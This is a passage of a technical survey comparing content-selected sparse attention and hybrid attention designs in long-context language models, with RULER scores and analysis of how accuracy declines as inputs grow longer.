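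Search models still favor the beginning of documents. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) moved the relevant content to later positions and found that accuracy dropped sharply for embedding models, which turn a document into a vector without access to the query. Rerankers, which typically process the query and the document together, were largely unaffected. This difference resembles the one between Longformer with and without global attention on the question. In both comparisons, models handle late evidence better when they can use the question while processing the document.

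## Attention to tokens selected by content

Content-selected sparse attention lets every token search the whole document, as global attention does for the question. For each query, an indexer that uses little compute scores the earlier tokens or blocks of tokens. The model keeps the $k$ with the highest scores and runs ordinary softmax attention on only those. Designers don't have to choose the important tokens in advance, and the model stores all keys and values because a later query may select them. In large sparse models, this design has largely replaced fixed patterns such as Longformer's.

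### DeepSeek's indexer

DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which appeared with the company's V3.2 model in 2025, selects individual tokens. As *LatentIndex* (2026) describes, a "lightning indexer" scores the earlier tokens, and the main attention uses only the top $k$. The score of an earlier token $s$ for the token at position $t$ is

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_h w_{t,h}\,\text{ReLU}\left(q^I_{t,h} \cdot k^I_s\right)$$

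The indexer uses its own smaller query and key vectors, $q^I$ and $k^I$. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the model computes the weights $w_{t,h}$ from the current token to set how much each indexer head counts. The indexer still compares every token with all earlier ones, so the number of comparisons remains quadratic, but each comparison takes much less computation.

A small change in an indexer's scores usually leaves the same tokens selected, so the model's prediction errors don't show how to adjust the scores. DeepSeek first trained the indexer alone to imitate the combined attention weights of the full-attention model's heads, then trained the whole model with selection switched on.

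*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adds a compression step that merges every few tokens into one entry before the indexer scores the entries. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), the smaller V4-Flash selects 512 entries in 21 of its layers, and 20 other layers attend to a copy of the text compressed 128 to 1. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with a million-token window. The two models differ in far more than attention, so this result doesn't show how selection affects accuracy.

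### What a budget of 2,048 tokens changes

With $k = 2{,}048$, a query in a million-token input attends to 0.2% of the tokens. The entropy of its attention can't exceed $\ln 2{,}048 \approx 7.6$, whereas attention spread evenly over a million tokens has an entropy of 13.8. If an evidence token's score is 8 higher than every other token's, it gets 59% of the weight among 2,048 selected tokens, compared with 0.3% among a million. The 59% stays the same as the input grows.

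That calculation is optimistic because selection keeps the tokens with the highest scores, including the irrelevant tokens that draw the most attention away from the evidence. Selection removes neutral filler much more reliably than it removes these competing tokens.

The main risk is now that the indexer fails to select the evidence, which then gets no weight. Suppose 0.1% of irrelevant tokens outscore the evidence. That is 128 tokens in an input of 128,000 and 1,000 in an input of a million, so the evidence is still among the 2,048 tokens selected. At ten million tokens, 10,000 irrelevant tokens outscore it, and that layer does not select it. Accuracy could therefore hold steady over a wide range of input lengths and then fall quickly.

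*Latent Sparse Attention* (Kubicek, Caciolai et al., 2026) tested how many tokens a perfect selector would need. Each query of Qwen-3.8-27B attended only to its true top $k$ tokens, the first four tokens and the latest 512. With $k = 512$ and inputs of 128,000 tokens, the model kept 98% of its full-attention accuracy on RULER. Finding a single needle worked even with $k = 16$. Accuracy fell first on the harder multi-key tasks, where the input contains many similar needles, and on common-word extraction, where the model must find the most repeated words in a long list. A small $k$ is therefore enough for most of these tasks, but finding the true top tokens requires comparing each query with every earlier token, which selection is supposed to avoid.

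### How a block average hides a relevant token

Native Sparse Attention, an earlier DeepSeek design, selects blocks of consecutive tokens instead of single tokens. According to *L2C2* (2026), each query attends to three things: a single compressed token for each block, the original tokens of the highest-scoring blocks, and a sliding window of recent text. The output combines the three results.

Compressing a block of tokens into a summary can hide the one token that matters. *RBS-Attention* (Song, Wei and Peng, 2026) calls this "mean dilution", which is a different problem from attention dilution. If the summary is the block's average key $c$, the block's score $q \cdot c$ is the average of its tokens' scores. A block of 128 tokens in which one scores 8 and the rest score 0 gets about 0.06, so it ranks below a block whose tokens all score 0.1.

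Song and colleagues used the distance $r$ from $c$ to the furthest key in the block as a warning sign. No token in the block can score higher than

$$q \cdot c + \lVert q \rVert\, r$$

so only blocks with a large $r$ can hide a token that scores far above the average. In their measurements, the fifth of blocks with the largest $r$ contained 39.5% of the blocks that mattered most to full attention, about twice the share expected by chance.

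RBS-Attention selects some blocks by their average score and others by that score plus a bonus for a large $r$. The bonus is zero up to the median $r$ and reaches the full bound at the 90th percentile. The method needs no training, and Qwen3-32B scored 88.7 on RULER with it and 89.5 with full attention. This is nearly the same accuracy with less computation, but it does not show that accuracy declines less as inputs grow longer.

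Selectors that need no training can get worse as inputs grow. *Block-Sparse Attention with Semantic-Geometric Decoupled Routing* (2026) reports that MInference, a training-free method, did well on RULER at 4,000 to 16,000 tokens but lost much of its accuracy at 128,000.

MiniMax avoids mean dilution by scoring every token and giving each block its highest token score. Its model keeps 16 blocks of 128 tokens, again 2,048 in total. MiniMax-M3 uses this method in 57 of its 60 layers, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026). The indexer is trained to match attention weights, as DeepSeek's is. After a warm-up period, however, training compares the indexer's scores with those weights only on the selected tokens, so it doesn't directly correct the indexer for wrongly skipping a block.

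*MiniMax Sparse Attention* reports RULER scores for a 109-billion-parameter test model, smaller than M3, in three versions:

| Version | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 79.8 | 75.0 | 72.0 |
| Selection from the start | 84.2 | 77.5 | – |
| Converted from full attention | 77.2 | 75.7 | 72.1 |

From 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, full attention lost 4.8 points, the model trained with selection from the start lost 6.7, and the converted model lost 1.5. At 128,000 tokens, the converted model scored higher than full attention on retrieval with several keys, queries or values (98.9 against 96.6) and slightly lower on tasks that count words across the whole input (45.0 against 46.4). Overall, MiniMax's method matched full attention with less computation, but there was no consistent sign that it reduced the decline.

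### When the evidence exceeds the budget

A fixed $k$ selects the same number of tokens for every query, but a question about a contract's start date may depend on one sentence, and a question about how many clauses mention a penalty may depend on hundreds. In *DashAttention*, Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) instead select blocks with entmax, which can give weights of exactly zero, so the number of selected blocks depends on the scores. They report accuracy comparable to full attention's with 75% of the attention removed, though the remaining 25% is a far larger share than 2,048 tokens out of a million.

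Several heads often share the same selected blocks to reduce memory transfers. DashAttention averages these heads' block weights, so the group keeps every block that any of them selected. This undoes some of the concentration that entmax provides. If four heads each pick ten blocks with no overlap, the group keeps 40, each with about a quarter of the weight its own head gave it.

When attention heads share a fixed budget of $k$ tokens, selecting a token for one head leaves less room for tokens that matter to others. Suppose a selector ranked tokens by their exact attention weight, averaged over heads. It would always keep a token with an average weight above $1/k$, because fewer than $k$ tokens can have that much. With $k = 2{,}048$ and 16 heads, a token is guaranteed selection if a single head gives it more than 0.8% of its weight. If the selector instead chooses 16 blocks of tokens, a block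 needs an average weight above one sixteenth for the same guarantee, and a single head can't provide that even by putting all its weight there. Small block budgets therefore leave little room for differences between heads. MiniMax's model, which has 64 heads, makes a separate selection for each group of 16, while DeepSeek's indexer makes one selection for all heads.

### Searching in stages

The indexer becomes the bottleneck in very long inputs. Kubicek and colleagues found that it took 98% of an attention layer's processing time at ten million tokens in GLM-5.3-Flash, a sparse model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Some designs therefore search in stages. The index of LongCat, another Chinese model family, scores blocks first and then only the tokens inside the best ones, and it reuses one layer's selection in the layers that follow. HISA also searches blocks before tokens, and PISA uses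 a tree with more levels. If an early stage in these designs wrongly rejects a block, later stages cannot recover its tokens, because they never score them individually.

Kubicek and colleagues compared several designs under equal conditions. They trained models with half a billion parameters from scratch on the same data, ending with inputs of 128,000 tokens. One layer in four used the attention under test, and the others used Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. Each sparse design attended to about 2,560 tokens per query. Latent Sparse Attention, their own design, groups tokens by similarity instead of position. These are the RULER scores:

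| Attention | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 53.9 | 42.5 | 38.1 | 34.7 | 36% |
| Latent Sparse Attention | 52.2 | 41.5 | 38.4 | 32.2 | 38% |
| Native Sparse Attention (blocks) | 39.4 | 31.6 | 25.2 | 19.2 | 51% |
| PISA (tree of blocks) | 56.2 | 40.4 | 26.6 | 14.6 | 74% |
| Sliding window | 26.7 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 89% |

Every sparse design lost at least as much accuracy as full attention as inputs grew longer. At 4,000 tokens, a budget of 2,560 tokens covers most of the input, and PISA scored higher than full attention. At 128,000 tokens, the same budget covers only 2% of the input, and PISA scored less than half as high as full attention. The models had trained at this length, so unfamiliar lengths can't explain the gap, and the block selectors are the likely cause. The models are small, though, and a larger model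 may learn to select better.

### Recursive Sparse Attention beyond the training length

The strongest evidence that selection can go with a smaller decline in accuracy comes from inputs longer than the training length. In *Recursive Sparse Attention*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3-4B to a tree-based design. Every 16 tokens have a summary, every 16 summaries have another summary, and so on. The model picks the best 256 summaries at the top level, scores their children, and repeats this until it reaches at most 4,096 individual tokens. The softmax also includes the rejected summaries, so distant text still has a small influence.

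The design also renumbers positions at each level, counting only the candidates, so no distance exceeds 4,095 however long the input is.

Wang and colleagues trained on inputs of 32,000 tokens and gave the other designs the same training data. They tested the others with YaRN and with DCA, which splits the input into chunks and reuses position numbers to keep distances within the trained range. The sparse versions in the table all attend to the same number of entries per query, about 11,600 at a million tokens, or 1.2% of the input. MoBA selects blocks by their average key.

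| Design | 32,000 tokens | 131,000 | 262,000 | 524,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive Sparse Attention | 94.7 | 83.3 | 75.9 | 69.7 | 60.5 |
| Full attention with DCA | 94.6 | 78.5 | 68.4 | 58.0 | 40.0 |
| Full attention with YaRN | 94.5 | 80.0 | 48.3 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek's selection with DCA | 95.2 | 77.5 | 65.7 | 55.2 | 36.8 |
| MoBA with DCA | 81.8 | 37.9 | 23.8 | 18.1 | 12.5 |

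As inputs grew from 131,000 tokens to a million, the recursive design lost 27% of its RULER score, while full attention with DCA lost 49%. However, this result is about length extrapolation.

The improvement seems to depend on both the position numbers and the quality of the selector. Selection alone doesn't explain it, because DeepSeek's method lost 53% with the same budget and distances in the trained range. When Wang and colleagues gave their own design ordinary position numbers stretched by YaRN, its score at a million tokens fell from 60.5 to 1.9. Removing a learned part of the summary keys lowered the score at that length by 23.4 points. Leaving the rejected summaries out of the softmax lowered it by only about two points, averaged over the four longer lengths.

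The next table gives scores by type of task at 131,000 and one million tokens. The retrieval column shows the average score on eight needle tasks. Variable tracking requires the model to follow a chain of assignments.

| Design | Retrieval | Variable tracking | Common words | Frequent words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive Sparse Attention | 88 → 68 | 99.6 → 95.0 | 84.8 → 23.1 | 88.7 → 85.4 |
| Full attention with DCA | 83 → 44 | 90.4 → 82.5 | 79.3 → 2.5 | 90.5 → 79.2 |
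| DeepSeek's selection with DCA | 82 → 37 | 89.3 → 71.2 | 81.8 → 21.9 | 86.3 → 72.9 |

Full attention lost even more than selection on common words, although one might expect selection to do worst on the last two columns, which require information from the whole text. The common-words task gets harder with length because the list of rare words grows while the number of common ones stays fixed. The most frequent words may be obvious from a small sample of the text, which would explain why those scores held up. Wang and colleagues used only 16 examples per task at a million tokens, so differences of a few points on a single task mean little.

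### Clusters instead of blocks

Grouping similar tokens makes mean dilution less likely, because a cluster's average resembles its members more closely. Latent Sparse Attention divides each stretch of 512 tokens into clusters of about eight similar tokens. It then compares the query with each cluster's average and keeps 4,096 tokens from the best-matching clusters.

Kubicek and colleagues added this selector to Qwen-3.8-27B without changing the model's own weights. On inputs of up to a million tokens, selection scored within five points of full attention, so its advantage there is that it needs less computation. At ten million tokens, far beyond the model's advertised window, selection scored 63.9 on RULER against 59.9 for full attention. It also scored 29.1 against 19.8 on PaperTrail, where the model must find and connect invented results planted in real research papers.

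Both versions used the same model weights and stretched positions in a similar way, so reduced dilution plausibly explains the advantage. However, the RULER gap is small, and each task had only 20 prompts at that length. Most of the gap came from retrieval with several queries (92 against 72) and from HotpotQA, where answers combine two documents (35 against 20). No version scored above 5 on the common-words task or the two hardest multi-key tasks.

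GLM-5.3-Flash already selects tokens by content, so that experiment compares two selectors. With its original selector, the model scored 100 at ten million tokens on the easiest multi-key task, on retrieving several values and on variable tracking. Latent Sparse Attention trailed the original by up to eight points between two and five million tokens. A version that searched the clusters through a tree scored 55.8 on RULER at ten million tokens, compared with 66.8 for one that evaluated every cluster. The experiment had no full-attention version of GLM for comparison, so it shows that selection can work at extreme lengths, but not that it reduces the decline.

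Kobayashi, Yamaguchi and Tokui (2026), in *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention*, used much larger clusters, of about 2,048 tokens from anywhere in the input. Their budget is a sixteenth of the input, or about 65,000 tokens out of a million, so dilution still grows with length. They tested two Qwen3.5 models on five of the harder RULER tasks and on MRCR with eight needles:

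| Model and attention | RULER, 256,000 tokens | 512,000 | 1 million | MRCR, 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, full | 85.7 | 84.4 | 73.2 | 84.6 | 65.5 | 56.4 |
| 35B, semantic blocks | 84.5 | 84.2 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 66.8 | 50.4 |
| 4B, full | 84.7 | 82.8 | 63.2 | 79.7 | 57.4 | 41.2 |
| 4B, semantic blocks | 82.7 | 81.8 | 55.2 | 78.8 | 56.1 | 39.9 |

Here, selecting tokens by content gives about the same accuracy with less computation at most lengths. But accuracy falls more steeply for the smaller model on RULER at a million tokens and for the larger model on MRCR at 512,000 tokens.

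The smaller model lost accuracy mainly on multi-key retrieval. At 512,000 tokens, its scores on the two hardest multi-key tasks fell from 99.0 to 95.0 and from 96.0 to 92.7, while its score on common-word extraction rose from 63.0 to 64.3. In the hardest task, the whole input consists of similar lines with long random identifiers. One cluster in this task grouped the leading digits of different identifiers, and the average of such a cluster gives little information about which identifier a query needs.

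Kobayashi and colleagues also replaced the clusters fitted to each input with clusters fitted once to ordinary text. With the same model, inputs and budget, accuracy on those two tasks fell to 12% and 1%.

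## Models that mix attention types across layers

Selecting tokens by content reduces computation within each layer. Hybrid models reduce it by giving only some layers access to the whole input and using sliding windows or linear attention in the rest. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) lists several current examples. In the layers without full access, Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet, while Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS use sliding windows.

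If a 48-layer model has one head per layer and uses full attention in every layer, the last token of a 100,000-token input compares its queries with 4.8 million keys. If only every fourth layer uses full attention and the rest use 128-token windows, the total falls to about 1.2 million. Replacing full attention also reduces storage. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that, for a 32,000-token input, a layer of their model would store 67 million numbers with full attention, 8.4 million with a 4,096-token window and 0.55 million with Gated DeltaNet.

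### How a distant fact reaches the question

Suppose a 16-layer hybrid model uses full attention in layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 and 128-token windows in the other layers. It reads a 100,000-token contract in which a clause near the start sets a 60-day notice period, and a question about that clause comes at the end.

In the first three layers, the token "60" can take in information from up to 381 tokens before it, so its vector can represent a notice period and not just a number. In layer 4, the model compares the query of the question's last token directly with the key of "60" and can copy the value of "60" to that last token. The next three layers combine that value with the nearby words of the question. With windowed attention alone, moving this information the same distance would take almost 800 layers.

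Each later full-attention layer lets the model search the input again, so a model with fewer of these layers has fewer chances to search. On a two-fact question such as BABILong's "Where is the milk?", the second search depends on the result of the first. It usually has to happen in the next full-attention layer, unless the model linked the two facts while reading or writes down the intermediate answer.

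If the layers that need less compute use linear attention, their running state can also carry the fact forward to the question. If later text overwrites the fact in that state, a full-attention layer can still find the original key. But dilution and rare distances remain a problem in the full-attention layers.

### Windows and linear attention with equal training

Liu, He and Qiu compared the two kinds of hybrid under well-matched conditions. They trained models with 376 million, 776 million and 1 billion parameters on the same 50 billion tokens in 4,000-token inputs, then on 5 billion more in 32,000-token inputs. They also trained 3-billion-parameter versions to check the main results. Each hybrid had one full-attention layer for every three layers that needed less computation. These lighter layers used either 128-token windows, Gated DeltaNet, or gated linear attention (GLA), which can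 discard old content but lacks Gated DeltaNet's overwriting rule. In the main versions, the full-attention layers had no position encoding.

The table gives scores for the 1-billion-parameter models after the short training and, following the arrow, after the long training:

| Model | RULER, 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | BABILong, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention with RoPE | 37.3 → 39.6 | 1.5 → 38.4 | 0.0 → 30.9 | 0.0 → 15.2 | 0.2 → 29.0 |
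| Window hybrid | 44.8 → 50.7 | 38.1 → 47.5 | 13.0 → 29.6 | 9.9 → 15.7 | 21.9 → 27.3 |
| GLA hybrid | 47.0 → 55.5 | 40.3 → 49.7 | 3.2 → 44.3 | 1.5 → 41.5 | 9.8 → 38.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 44.7 → 48.7 | 27.5 → 43.7 | 11.6 → 41.8 | 9.6 → 28.6 | 15.6 → 38.8 |

After the short training, the window hybrid extrapolated best overall, although Gated DeltaNet came close on RULER at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. The long training reversed the order. From 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the window hybrid lost 42% of its RULER score, GLA lost 20% and Gated DeltaNet lost 14%. Full attention, the design the window hybrid was meant to improve on, lost only 22%, but it scored lower than the window hybrid at most lengths.

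Liu and colleagues also conclude that linear hybrids do better than window hybrids within the training length. Before the long training, the GLA hybrid led at all three smaller sizes, by 1.5 to 7 points in the average over both tests up to 4,000 tokens. But the Gated DeltaNet hybrid with 1 billion parameters averaged 39.4, below the window hybrid's 44.1.

The reversal was weaker in the largest models. At 3 billion parameters, the relative drop in RULER score from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens was 28% for the window hybrid, 27% for GLA, 23% for Gated DeltaNet and 34% for full attention. When attention types were mixed among the heads of each layer instead of between layers, the 3-billion-parameter window hybrid scored 50.5 at 32,000 tokens and the GLA hybrid scored 47.4. The advantage of linear attention after long training may depend on model size and on how the types are mixed.

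### Removing position encoding from the full layers

Leaving RoPE out of the full-attention layers helped both kinds of hybrid. After the short training, it raised the 1-billion-parameter window hybrid's RULER score at 8,000 tokens from 14.2 to 38.1, and the GLA hybrid's from 12.3 to 40.3. After the long training, the gains at 32,000 tokens were smaller, from 24.7 to 29.6 for the window hybrid and from 36.2 to 44.3 for the GLA hybrid. The window and GLA layers still provide information about word order, so the full-attention layers can match content without RoPE. Training with RoPE and removing it only for the long phase gave no consistent benefit.

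A model can get much of this benefit with full attention in every layer. Liu and colleagues trained another model this way, but with RoPE in only three quarters of the layers. At 3 billion parameters, after the long training, it scored 70.4 on RULER at 4,000 tokens and 50.2 at 32,000. The model with RoPE in every layer scored 48.3 and 32.0, and GLA, the best hybrid that mixed attention types across layers, scored 67.2 and 49.3. A hybrid's lead over an ordinary transformer can therefore come partly from its position encoding.

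### Why the window hybrid gained less from long texts

After the long training, the window hybrids got much better at predicting text early in an input, but only slightly better at predicting text late in an input. The matrices that produce queries and keys had also changed much more in the window layers than in the full-attention layers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the training mostly improved the window layers, which can't use distant text.

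Two changes raised the 1-billion-parameter model's RULER scores. Widening the windows to 2,048 tokens for the long training raised its score at 32,000 tokens from 29.6 to 36.7. Adding a training objective called LongCE, which gives more weight to predictions that benefit from distant text, raised it further to 41.7, about the same as Gated DeltaNet's score. At 64,000 tokens, the two changes together raised the score from 15.7 to 37.2.

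The improvements fit the explanation but don't prove it, because a wider window also gives each layer direct access to more text. Wider windows lowered scores when the models used them from the start. After the short training, a 776-million-parameter model with 128-token windows scored 11.7 at 32,000 tokens, and one with 4,096-token windows scored 3.0. When inputs are 4,000 tokens long, a 4,096-token window covers the whole input, so the full-attention layers may never have to learn to retrieve.

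### Entropy and the division of labor

To find out what each layer contributes, Liu and colleagues gave the models a needle test and recorded how often the needle was among the 64 tokens a head attended to most. They also measured the entropy of each head's attention and divided it by the logarithm of the input length, so that 0 means all the weight is on one token and 1 means it is spread evenly.

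Linear attention has no attention weights, so they needed a substitute. They measured how strongly the output at position $t$ depends on the value at position $s$:

$$\alpha_{t,s} = \left\|\frac{\partial o_t}{\partial v_s}\right\|_2$$

and rescaled the results to sum to one. For softmax attention, this gives exactly the ordinary attention weight.

Full-attention heads without position encoding found the needle most often. They also spread their attention widely, and their attention entropy rose with input length. Window heads almost never found the needle, and their entropy barely changed. In GLA and Gated DeltaNet, entropy fell as inputs grew longer. Liu and colleagues infer that a few full-attention heads locate distant information roughly, and that the more concentrated heads around them reduce the resulting noise.

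Dividing by the logarithm can lower a head's score on longer inputs even when its behavior hasn't changed. A head that always spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens has a score of 0.58 at 4,096 tokens and 0.47 at 32,768. This may also explain some of the fall in linear attention's scores.

In a separate experiment, the researchers added random noise to either the local heads (windowed, linear or RoPE) or the heads without position encoding, in models with equal numbers of each. Scores on 4,000-token inputs fell more when the noise was in the local heads. This doesn't show that the local heads, rather than those without position encoding, find the evidence, because the model also needs local processing to understand the question and to produce any answer.

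The rising entropy in the full layers suggests dilution. To counter it, Liu and colleagues multiplied the attention scores in those layers by $\ln n / \ln 4096$, which is 1.25 for an input of 32,768 tokens. With no further training, the 1-billion-parameter window hybrid's RULER score at that length rose from 13.0 to 40.9, compared with the 29.6 it reached after 5 billion tokens of long training.

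The same change did not help the Gated DeltaNet hybrid, whose score went from 11.6 to 11.1. Its linear layers had never accumulated a state over more than 4,000 tokens in training. When the researchers restricted those layers to roughly the latest 4,000 tokens, the score rose to 27.8. Scaling the attention scores in the full layers as well raised it to 38.2. Dilution can therefore be a serious problem in a hybrid's full layers, but fixing it helps little if the layers that feed them are also failing.

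### HySparse and the cost of having few full layers

A hybrid's mixing ratio is the ratio of full-attention layers to layers that need less computation. Liu and colleagues varied the mix of attention heads, rather than layers, in their two smaller models. One head without position encoding for every three with it worked best in most cases, and adding more heads without it made extrapolation worse. Most large hybrids use a similar ratio.

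Gao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried a much more extreme ratio in *HySparse*. Their 7-billion-parameter models have one full-attention layer for every three cheaper ones, but their 80-billion-parameter models have one for every eleven, so only five of the 49 layers use full attention. They compared full attention, a hybrid with 128-token windows, and their own design, HySparse.

In HySparse, each full-attention layer records which blocks of tokens received the most attention. The sparse layers that follow use less compute because they attend only to the top 16 blocks (1,024 tokens) and a 128-token window. They reuse the keys and values that the full-attention layer has already stored, so attending to these blocks needs no extra storage. HySparse also has no separate indexer that could select the wrong tokens, but the sparse layers may need different tokens from those the full-attention layer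 attended to.

These are the RULER scores:

| Model size and input length | Full attention | Window hybrid | HySparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 16,000 tokens | 93.0 | 91.6 | 94.1 |
| 7B, 32,000 tokens | 88.2 | 84.2 | 89.3 |
| 80B, 16,000 tokens | 93.6 | 72.7 | 90.6 |
| 80B, 32,000 tokens | 82.1 | 69.5 | 87.4 |

At 7 billion parameters, HySparse and full attention each lost about 5% of their scores between the two lengths, while the window hybrid lost 8%. At 80 billion, the window hybrid lost only 4%, but it was already 21 points behind full attention at 16,000 tokens, so its small relative drop is not much of an achievement.

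The large window hybrid could still find a simple needle. It failed when a task required exact details, several pieces of evidence or a count over the whole text:

| Task (80B, 16,000 tokens) | Full attention | Window hybrid | HySparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest single needle | 100.0 | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| Random identifier in essays | 92.6 | 70.8 | 99.0 |
| Hardest task with several keys | 93.0 | 69.4 | 99.6 |
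| Several values for one key | 94.9 | 57.8 | 91.3 |
| Variable tracking | 95.4 | 66.7 | 90.3 |
| Most common words | 74.5 | 13.3 | 40.2 |

HySparse recovered most of the losses except on the common-words task. The smaller HySparse model outscored full attention on that task by 60.8 to 37.1 at the same length, so the budget of 1,024 tokens is probably not the cause, even though the task needs information from the whole input.

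Within each size, all three designs trained on the same number of tokens, 1.2 trillion for the smaller models and 500 billion for the larger. This makes the comparison between designs fairly reliable, although the large full-attention model also had gates on its attention output to stabilize training. The comparison between ratios is much less reliable because the 80-billion-parameter models also use only part of their network for each token, have half as many key-value heads and trained on less text. The ratio may therefore not be the only reason the window hybrid did so badly. But the large HySparse model has the same five full-attention layers, so access to distant tokens in the other layers can evidently make up for most of the loss.

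In a 7-billion-parameter version without shared keys and values, removing the local attention window from those layers lowered accuracy on the GSM8K school mathematics problems from 37.7% to 29.7%. Gao and colleagues had thought the selected blocks might already include any nearby tokens the model needed.

### OLMo Hybrid and Kimi Linear

Merrill, Li and colleagues compared windows with linear attention in a model trained on far more text. Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has three window layers for every full one. OLMo Hybrid replaces the window layers with Gated DeltaNet. For long inputs, the team extended it once with YaRN, as in Olmo 3, and once by removing RoPE (DroPE):

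| Model (RULER scores) | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 | 26% |
| OLMo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 | 17% |
| OLMo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 | 8% |

Olmo 3's windows cover 4,096 tokens, so they work like full attention at the shortest length, where Olmo 3 scores highest. It falls behind as soon as the input is longer than a window.

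The paper's headline gain is 14.1 points at 64,000 tokens, but the gain is only 6 points when both models use YaRN. The other 8.1 points come from removing RoPE (DroPE). The comparison doesn't include Olmo 3 with DroPE, so a window hybrid might have gained just as much from DroPE.

Merrill and colleagues call the comparison "largely clean". Both models trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, and they have 6.8 and 7.0 billion parameters. However, the hybrid's later training used a different selection of data and twice the batch size, and merged the results of two runs. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models that are better matched, and those with linear layers also did better after long training.

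Kimi Linear, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, combines layers of Kimi Delta Attention, a relative of Gated DeltaNet, with layers of latent attention. It uses 3 billion of its 48 billion parameters for each token. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained it by the same recipe as a full-attention model, which had latent attention in every layer. After training on 1.4 trillion tokens, Kimi Linear scored 84.3 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, compared with 81.3 for the full-attention model and 80.5 for a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, according to a Chinese translation of the report, *Kimi Linear* (2026).

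Kimi Linear led the full-attention model by three points at 128,000 tokens. The two models had the same size and training data, but a score at one length doesn't measure how much accuracy falls as inputs grow. Kimi Linear also led by 51.0 to 47.2 on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, with inputs of 4,000 tokens, so its lead at 128,000 may come from being a better model in general.

The LEAPS tests by Yen and colleagues provide scores by length. On MRCR and GraphWalks, Kimi Linear's percentage drop in score was about half that of Gemma 4 31B, a window hybrid. This ranking matches the one in OLMo Hybrid, but Kimi Linear and Gemma come from different companies and differ in size, data and training, so the comparison is weak evidence about their attention.

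### Sparse attention in the remaining full layers

The few full layers in a hybrid may not need to attend to every token either. *How Much Dense Attention is Necessary?* (Wang, Razanajato and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3.5-9B. In each full layer, the researchers calculated the attention weights as usual, kept only the 256 to 2,048 tokens with the highest average weight across heads, and recomputed attention on those. On RULER-style tests from 4,000 to 100,000 tokens, the score stayed within 0.48 points of full attention at every length. A small number of tokens was enough, as in the test of a perfect selector by Kubicek and colleagues, but an indexer would still have to find those tokens with less compute than full attention.

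Moonshot has since added such an indexer to the full-attention layers of its largest models. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Kimi K3 has 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of latent attention. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, keeps the 69 linear-attention layers and uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention in the other 24.

MiniMax mixed linear and softmax attention in MiniMax-01, returned to full attention in M2, and uses content-selected sparse attention in most layers of M3. The company's own tests showed no consistent reduction in accuracy loss on longer inputs, so lower cost is a more likely reason for the latest change than steadier accuracy.
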